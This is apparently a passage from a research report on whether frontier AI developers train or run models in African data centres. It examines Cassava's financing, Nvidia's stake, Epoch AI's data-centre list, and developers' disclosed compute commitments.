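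### Cassava's talks to raise $1 billion

*Cassava reportedly seeks up to $1bn for Nvidia chips for African AI* (Popa, 2026) relayed a November 2026 Bloomberg report that Cassava was talking to investors in the United States and the Middle East about raising money for GPUs. Two days later, Musonza (2026) wrote that the amount was still under negotiation and that some of the money would go to fibre and data centres. Musonza cites only "market reports", so the two articles may well share a source.

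At $60,000 per GPU, including supporting infrastructure, $1 billion would pay for about 16,700 GPUs. That is more than enough for the roughly 10,000 still missing from Cassava's five-country plan, but less than half of the 38,000 more that Cassava needs to reach 40,000 by 2030. Those 38,000 would cost about $2.3 billion.

This would be a very large sum for the group. Liquid's revenue was $782 million in the year to February 2026, and it refinanced its debts only in April 2026, replacing a $620 million bond and a large rand loan with new loans, a $300 million bond and money from its owners. Fitch then raised its credit rating to B-, which is still well below investment grade.

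Cassava Technologies says the refinancing included a "fresh equity injection" of $195 million into Liquid, but the audited accounts give $137.5 million, including repayment of debts that other companies in the group owed to Liquid. Another $50 million is due by April 2027, for a total of $187.5 million. If that $50 million is late, Liquid will have to use spare cash above a set limit to repay its lenders. Cassava therefore needs new money for more than chips.

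The talks should not change the count of Africa's GPUs, because even a completed deal would show only that Cassava could afford more chips. But the deal's documents might show who will rent the equipment, since investors putting up hundreds of millions of dollars usually want to know.

### Raxio and the International Finance Corporation

Raxio, founded in 2018, builds small data centres in countries with few of them. IFC's *Summary of Investment Information* (2024) describes an investment of up to $100 million in ten Raxio sites with a combined capacity of 13.5 MW and a total cost of $293 million. IFC approved the investment in July 2024 and made it in May 2025. The target markets include Uganda, Ethiopia, Mozambique and Angola.

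The sites average 1.35 MW each and cost about $22 million per megawatt ($293 million ÷ 13.5). Epoch AI estimates that land and construction for a large AI data centre cost $12 million per megawatt. Small sites are probably more expensive per megawatt because each needs its own power connection, security and backup equipment.

IFC lists the types of customer Raxio's sites are designed for, including hyperscalers, banks and telephone companies, but does not name the actual tenants or mention AI chips. If a single site's 1.35 MW is all IT load and the site held nothing else, it could power about 900 H200s, so a small AI cluster is possible. Importing those chips into the Democratic Republic of the Congo, another of the target markets, would require a US licence.

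IFC has also invested in Cassava's group, so Raxio and Cassava share an investor. This does not link Raxio to Google or Nvidia, because IFC invests in many unrelated companies, and following shared investors far enough would connect almost any two large businesses.

### What Nvidia's stake in Cassava proves

Nvidia's stake in Cassava is a documented ownership link, and it gives Nvidia a reason to want Cassava to succeed. It may also make Cassava less likely to buy a competitor's chips. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Invests $2 Billion More in CoreWeave, Offers New Chip* (2026) describes Nvidia's purchase of CoreWeave shares as "circular financing", in which a supplier invests in a customer that then buys its products. The Cassava stake could work the same way, though so far on a tiny scale.

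A minority stake like Nvidia's in Cassava does not normally give control. Nvidia could have negotiated a board seat or a promise that Cassava would buy its chips, but such terms would be in a private shareholder agreement. The investment does not show that Cassava gets chips sooner than other customers, or that anyone uses them for frontier work.

Nvidia's stake in Cassava can look more significant than it is because Nvidia invests in other companies that do serve frontier developers. Nscale is seeking about $2 billion in financing from Nvidia and has Anthropic as a customer. Nscale's agreement with Anthropic shows that it works for Anthropic, and would be equally good evidence if Nvidia had no involvement.

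Musonza writes that Google and Nvidia, as shareholders, link Cassava "directly to two of the world's largest AI technology developers". This is fair for Google, a frontier developer that makes the Gemini models. Nvidia's link is less direct, since it mainly supplies and finances such developers. Its $25 million investment in Cassava is also about one four-thousandth of the $105 billion of financing it agreed to back for OpenAI's data centres.

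### Does this amount to dependence?

Some critics argue that African data centres depend on foreign companies even if no frontier developer uses them. iAfrica calls the sovereignty offered by Egypt's new AI factory "jurisdictional rather than structural". The data stays in Egypt, but the chips are Nvidia's and the operator is a company headquartered in the UK and backed by the American government.

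*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) similarly distinguishes legal sovereignty (jurisdiction and formal ownership) from operational sovereignty (the practical ability to run and change a system). A country could have strict data laws and still be unable to expand its computing if another government restricted exports. US licensing rules make this a real possibility for Egypt.

Depending on a single supplier is risky even without government restrictions. When Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, The Herald Ghana's *Cassava plans $720m AI infrastructure expansion across five African countries* warned that a change in the company's priorities could affect Africa's access to chips. No African partner had announced a delay.

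A country can arguably depend on foreign chips and still govern what happens to its data. Rachel Adams of the Global Center on AI Governance, whom iAfrica quotes from earlier reporting, accepts that digital sovereignty cannot mean complete independence from global supply chains, but says it can mean more control over sensitive data, better terms when governments buy technology, and clearer accountability for foreign providers. Mauritius Telecom's memorandum is a small example, since it allows the use of Cassava's computers and models only where customers give permission.

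Countries can also spread their purchases across several suppliers. Egypt is working with Cassava, Nvidia and Huawei, among others, which iAfrica describes as a hedge against pressure from any one of them. This protects them less if several of the suppliers use Nvidia's chips, but Huawei offers a different source.

Each side is right about a different kind of service. Local rules can control who sees a hospital's records on a rented GPU in Cape Town, and the GPU will keep working if Nvidia stops selling new ones. Local rules offer much less protection when Cassava's exchange forwards a request to a model abroad, because the data leaves the country and the developer can withdraw the model. An African project's independence therefore depends on which services it sells as well as who owns its shares.

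### What a contract would have to disclose

| Term | What it would settle |
|---|---|
| The customer, and anyone it is renting for | Whether a frontier developer is involved |
| The building, and any right to move the work | Whether the computing happens in Africa |
| The model and number of chips, and whether they are shared | How much computing the customer gets |
| The permitted use | Whether to look for a training link or an inference link |
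| Start and end dates, and any conditions | Whether the arrangement is in force |
| Minimum payments | Whether the customer has committed money or only expressed interest |

Companies can disclose a contract's value and terms without identifying the customer. SOAR AI, an American data-centre company, has announced two four-year orders worth $1.17 billion, according to BIC Magazine's *SOAR AI secures ip to $1 billion equity facility*. The customer will have exclusive use of the AMD chips and must pay whether or not it uses them. The orders are due to start in December 2026 and June 2027, but the announcement describes the customer only as "a large AI customer", so they cannot be tied to a frontier developer.

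Tracing a link between the Cape Town site and frontier AI would mainly require the customer's name, the number of GPUs reserved for that customer there, and what the customer may do with them. Cassava could keep the price secret. A contract would establish only a right to use the chips, so documenting a training link would also require the developer or Cassava to confirm that training had taken place.

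## Starting from the frontier developers' known data centres

No publicly known contract places a frontier developer's work in an African data centre. Another way to look for a link is to start with the data centres the developers are known to use and check whether any are in Africa.

None of the frontier developers' known data centres appears to be in Africa. The best public list is Epoch AI's database of AI data centres, which covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing power on 3 December 2026. It has no African entry, which makes a large training site on the continent very unlikely but is almost no evidence against a small inference site.

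### Where the leading developers train and run models

The table lists one large site for each of the five big developers. The figures come from Epoch AI, and those for Google come from Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*.

| Developer | Site | Owner of the chips | IT load | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI | Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| Anthropic | New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
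| OpenAI | Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Meta | Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| Google DeepMind (speculative) | Omaha, Nebraska | Google | 237 MW | 199,000 |

All five are in the United States. The database also lists sites abroad that these developers may use. For example, Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI uses a CoreWeave data centre in Norway and that Google DeepMind uses a Google site near London.

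Epoch AI records which developer uses a site but not whether the developer trains or runs models there. An entry for an African site would therefore show a link to that developer, but not what kind.

### How Epoch AI finds a site

Epoch AI's researchers start from company announcements, news, other databases, social media and their own older list of GPU clusters. For example, they learned of Amazon's data centres in Mississippi from the New York Times. They knew the county, so they searched satellite images of it for freshly cleared land. They recognised the buildings by their resemblance to an Amazon site in Indiana.

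They also find some sites by accident. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus in an Ohio business park, they came across an Amazon site and a Microsoft site.

These methods work best where AI data centres are already common. Africa has no known large AI data centres to search around or compare with, although the news would still report a big project there.

Epoch AI prioritises sites with the most computing power but includes smaller ones outside the United States to make its list more global. It mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024. It adds a planned site only if construction has started and completion looks reasonably likely, so the Olkaria project in Kenya would not qualify.

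### Confident, likely and speculative users

Epoch AI marks each owner and user it names as "confident", "likely" or "speculative". The owner is whoever owns the chips. When its list had 96 sites, Epoch AI named an owner for 86 of them and a user for 71.

Globaia (2026), which republishes the data as an interactive chart, has a copy from September with 86 sites in order of their eventual computing power. Among the 29 smallest, the users break down as follows:

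| Marking of the user | Number of sites |
|---|---|
| Confident | 7 |
| Likely | 4 |
| Speculative | 8 |
| No user named | 10 |

In all seven cases where Epoch AI is confident about the user, the user is Meta or SpaceXAI working on its own chips. Epoch AI did not confidently identify any developer that rents computing at these smaller sites. A developer in Africa would probably rent too, so even if Epoch AI listed the site, it might have to guess the user or leave the field blank.

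### Checking the list for Africa

In August 2026, Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* described 75 sites "across North America, Europe, and Asia". By September the list also had a site in Melbourne, Australia.

The September list almost certainly had no African site. The 29 smallest sites in Globaia's copy are in the United States, China, Australia, Norway, Indonesia and the United Kingdom, and the largest of them has about 167,000 H100-equivalents. An African site higher up the list would have to be bigger than that, which would take about 140 MW. No African data centre of that size is known to be operating, and one under construction would account for more than half of the 238 MW that the Africa Data Centres Association (ADCA) counts.

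The list had grown to 99 sites by the end of November. Epoch AI's summary gives two Malaysian sites as examples from outside the United States and mentions none in Africa. Readers can easily check the latest additions in the downloadable table from Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026), which gives the country of every site.

### What the absence shows

Epoch AI's 46% figure is the computing power at its listed sites as a share of the world total implied by chip sales. The 90% interval runs from 30% to 79%, so between 21% and 70% of the world's AI computing power could be at unlisted sites.

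In September, the listed sites had about 13.9 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put coverage at 44% that month, which implies about 32 million worldwide, including about 18 million at unlisted sites. The unlisted total is far more than Africa could hold, so the coverage figure alone cannot rule out any amount of unlisted capacity there.

A site's size matters much more. Epoch AI warns that it may be missing many data centres below 100 MW, which together could have a lot of computing power. But a frontier training site would be hard to miss, because it would need a new power supply and billions of dollars, and its construction would be visible in free satellite images.

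Large sites can still go unlisted, as in China, which had only three of the 86 sites in September. Globaia's *The Build-out* attributes this low count to the limits of open sources. African sites are unlikely to go unlisted in the same way, because governments and operators there tend to announce data centres long before they build them, as in Kenya.

However, the database has missed small sites that are already known. Cassava's cluster in Cape Town is not on the September list, and neither are the four South African cloud regions where the Oxford census found AI chips. The smallest site on the list has 11,470 H100-equivalents and the smallest outside the United States has about 32,000, so the Cape Town cluster, with 2,000, is far too small even for the lower threshold Epoch AI applies abroad.

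The smallest entry, a cluster that xAI put in part of a shared data centre in Atlanta, suggests what it would take to identify a tenant in an African colocation building. Satellite images were little help because the cooling equipment also serves other tenants. Epoch AI knows the number of chips because xAI gave documents to a county development authority and Business Insider reported on them. A developer renting space in Johannesburg might never have to file similar documents.

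A rough calculation shows how differently the absence should affect the two cases. The calculation assumes that the database would include 90% of African sites large enough for frontier training but only 1% of small inference sites. These percentages and the starting probabilities in the table are guesses.

| Possible African site | Probability before checking the list | Probability after finding no African site |
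|---|---|---|
| Large training site | 10% | About 1% |
| Small inference site | 30% | Still about 30% |

Cloud companies' model lists are therefore a much better place to look for an inference link.

### How much AI computing could Africa hold?

Even if every active data centre in Africa held nothing but modern AI chips, the continent would have less than a third of the computing power of Colossus 2. Colossus 2's own figures give a conversion rate:

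1,475,000 H100-equivalents ÷ 1,246 MW ≈ 1,184 per MW

360 MW × 1,184 ≈ 426,000 H100-equivalents

The table repeats this for other amounts of capacity, using the September global estimate of 32 million. That is about double the 15 million reported in January in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

| What holds the chips | IT load | H100-equivalents | Compared with Colossus 2 | Share of the world |
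|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassava's Cape Town cluster, as it is now | 2–3 MW | About 2,000 | 0.13% | 0.006% |
| Teraco's Isando campus, if full of AI chips | 70 MW | 83,000 | 6% | 0.3% |
| All of Africa's active capacity (ADCA count) | 360 MW | 426,000 | 29% | 1.3% |
| All of Africa's commercial capacity (wider count) | 560 MW | 663,000 | 45% | 2.1% |

The world shares are uncertain because the estimate of the list's coverage is uncertain. The ADCA row would be 2.4% of the world's computing if the list covered 79% of it in September, but 0.9% if the list covered 30%.

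Computing capacity also depends on the choice of chips. With Google's newest chips, 360 MW would power the equivalent of about 506,000 H100s, based on a Google site in Virginia that uses them. With Huawei's Ascend 910C, it would power the equivalent of about 175,000, based on Huawei's data centre at Horinger in northern China. Horinger has a fifth of Colossus 2's power but, according to Epoch AI, only 7% of its computing capacity.

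The calculation assumes that all 360 MW is IT load, that operators could remove every bank, telephone company and ordinary cloud customer, and that every building could cool racks of AI chips, which many cannot. The true figure is far lower. Cassava's cluster is less than half a percent of the 426,000, and nothing suggests that the cloud regions and smaller clusters come close to making up the rest.

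Training also needs chips to be close together, so the relevant limit is the capacity of a single data centre rather than the continental total. Epoch AI normally counts buildings as one data centre if they are within about 10 kilometres of each other and share an operator or hardware owner. By that definition, Isando is one of the largest data centres in Africa. Even if it were full of modern chips, it would have less computing power than the roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents that xAI used to train Grok 4, a 2025 model.

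### What the developers disclose

Anthropic's filings for its stock-market listing show how much computing it has bought and from whom. The first public version, on 26 October 2026, blacked out the total, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). An update put the total at $895.4 billion through 2045, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. By 10 November the total was $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due by the end of September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

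Press accounts of the filings break these commitments down by supplier, not by country. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Files for IPO at up to $2 Trillion Valuation* lists the four largest cloud agreements. The last two rows of the table come from other announcements and filings.

| Supplier | Size | Runs until | Location given |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | Two data-centre clusters |
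| Google Cloud | $114.5 billion | July 2033 | None |
| Amazon Web Services | $110 billion | April 2036 | None |
| Microsoft Azure | $44.9 billion | May 2033 | None |
| Fluidstack | $50 billion plan | No end date given | Texas and New York |
| TeraWulf | About 401 MW | 20-year lease | Kentucky |

When Anthropic or a partner gives a location, it is in the United States. The Independent's *Anthropic announces $50B investment in new US data centers* reports that Anthropic named the two states for its Fluidstack project but not the exact sites. In August 2026, the Australian investment group Macquarie announced a company that will build data centres for Anthropic "with an initial focus on the United States" (Macquarie, 2026).

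The suppliers' own filings can be more specific. In the investors' newsletter *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors found the Kentucky lease in a TeraWulf filing and the two clusters in SpaceX's prospectus. It also found that a reported $6.8 billion deal with CoreWeave appears in a CoreWeave press release but in none of the company's securities filings. Since a deal that large can be missing from filings, the absence of a small African contract is very little evidence that none exists.

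Even a large African project could be hard to spot in the totals. A 100 MW site costing $3.8 billion would be 0.4% of Anthropic's commitments. Amazon may also send Claude requests to any of its commercial regions, so a small part of its $110 billion could in principle pay for computing in Cape Town without any filing mentioning the city.

Even if a developer named a site, that would not show whether it used the site for training, research and internal work or for serving customers. Anthropic runs its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). At least 66% of its spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use, and at most 27% to serving paying customers. Anthropic does not disclose how it divides its spending between these uses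 or what it does at each site.

OpenAI has filed confidentially for a stock market listing, so there is no public prospectus to compare. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* describes OpenAI's Stargate as a $500 billion plan whose costs OpenAI expects to share with SoftBank, Oracle and the investor MGX. That total does not show where the computers are, though individual Stargate sites such as Abilene are public. OpenAI's programmes with national governments should be judged, like Rwanda's agreement with Anthropic, by whether they commit anyone to providing computing capacity at a specific place.

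Cloud companies' financial reports are more useful for counting chips than for locating them. Epoch AI uses company disclosures and comments to investors to estimate how many chips Amazon, Google and Microsoft own. It does not break these estimates down by country, and it notes that American cloud companies often build abroad.

### Could a country in the global South host frontier training?

Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) argued in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* that countries outside the United States, China and Europe could help prevent a global catastrophe caused by advanced AI, and that researchers paid too much attention to those three. If a crucial training site were in India, Singapore or Brazil, that country's laws would matter to everyone.

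They described two ways this might happen. A country could build its own supercomputer, or a cloud company could put an important data centre there. As evidence for the first, they cited India, which had built 18 supercomputers, four of them on the TOP500 list.

A place on that list is a poor indicator of whether a machine could train a frontier model. Cassava's cluster made the top 40 with only 0.13% of the computing power that Colossus 2 has now.

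The cloud route looks more plausible, at least in South-East Asia. Epoch AI lists two large sites in Malaysia and an Oracle data centre in Batam, Indonesia. The Batam site has about 84,000 H100-equivalents, not far short of what Grok 4 needed. But Epoch AI names no user there, so the listing isn't evidence that anyone has trained a frontier model in Indonesia.

Colossus 2 has about 3.5 times the active capacity that the ADCA reports for all of Africa. If African operators finished everything they have under construction or planned, the total would be 1,254 MW, almost exactly what Colossus 2 has today. Epoch AI finds that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that rate, the largest site would have about 2.5 GW by the autumn of 2027.

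Abungu and colleagues also expected countries in the global South to matter for reasons that do not depend on giant data centres: people there could adapt openly released models, and their governments help to write international rules.

The full Olkaria project is the clearest example of how an African country might have hosted frontier training. If all of its 1,000 MW were IT load, it could hold about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, or 80% of Colossus 2's total. But the record for computing power at a single site has been doubling every seven months. Even if construction began now and took only two years, Olkaria would probably open with far less computing power than the largest sites.
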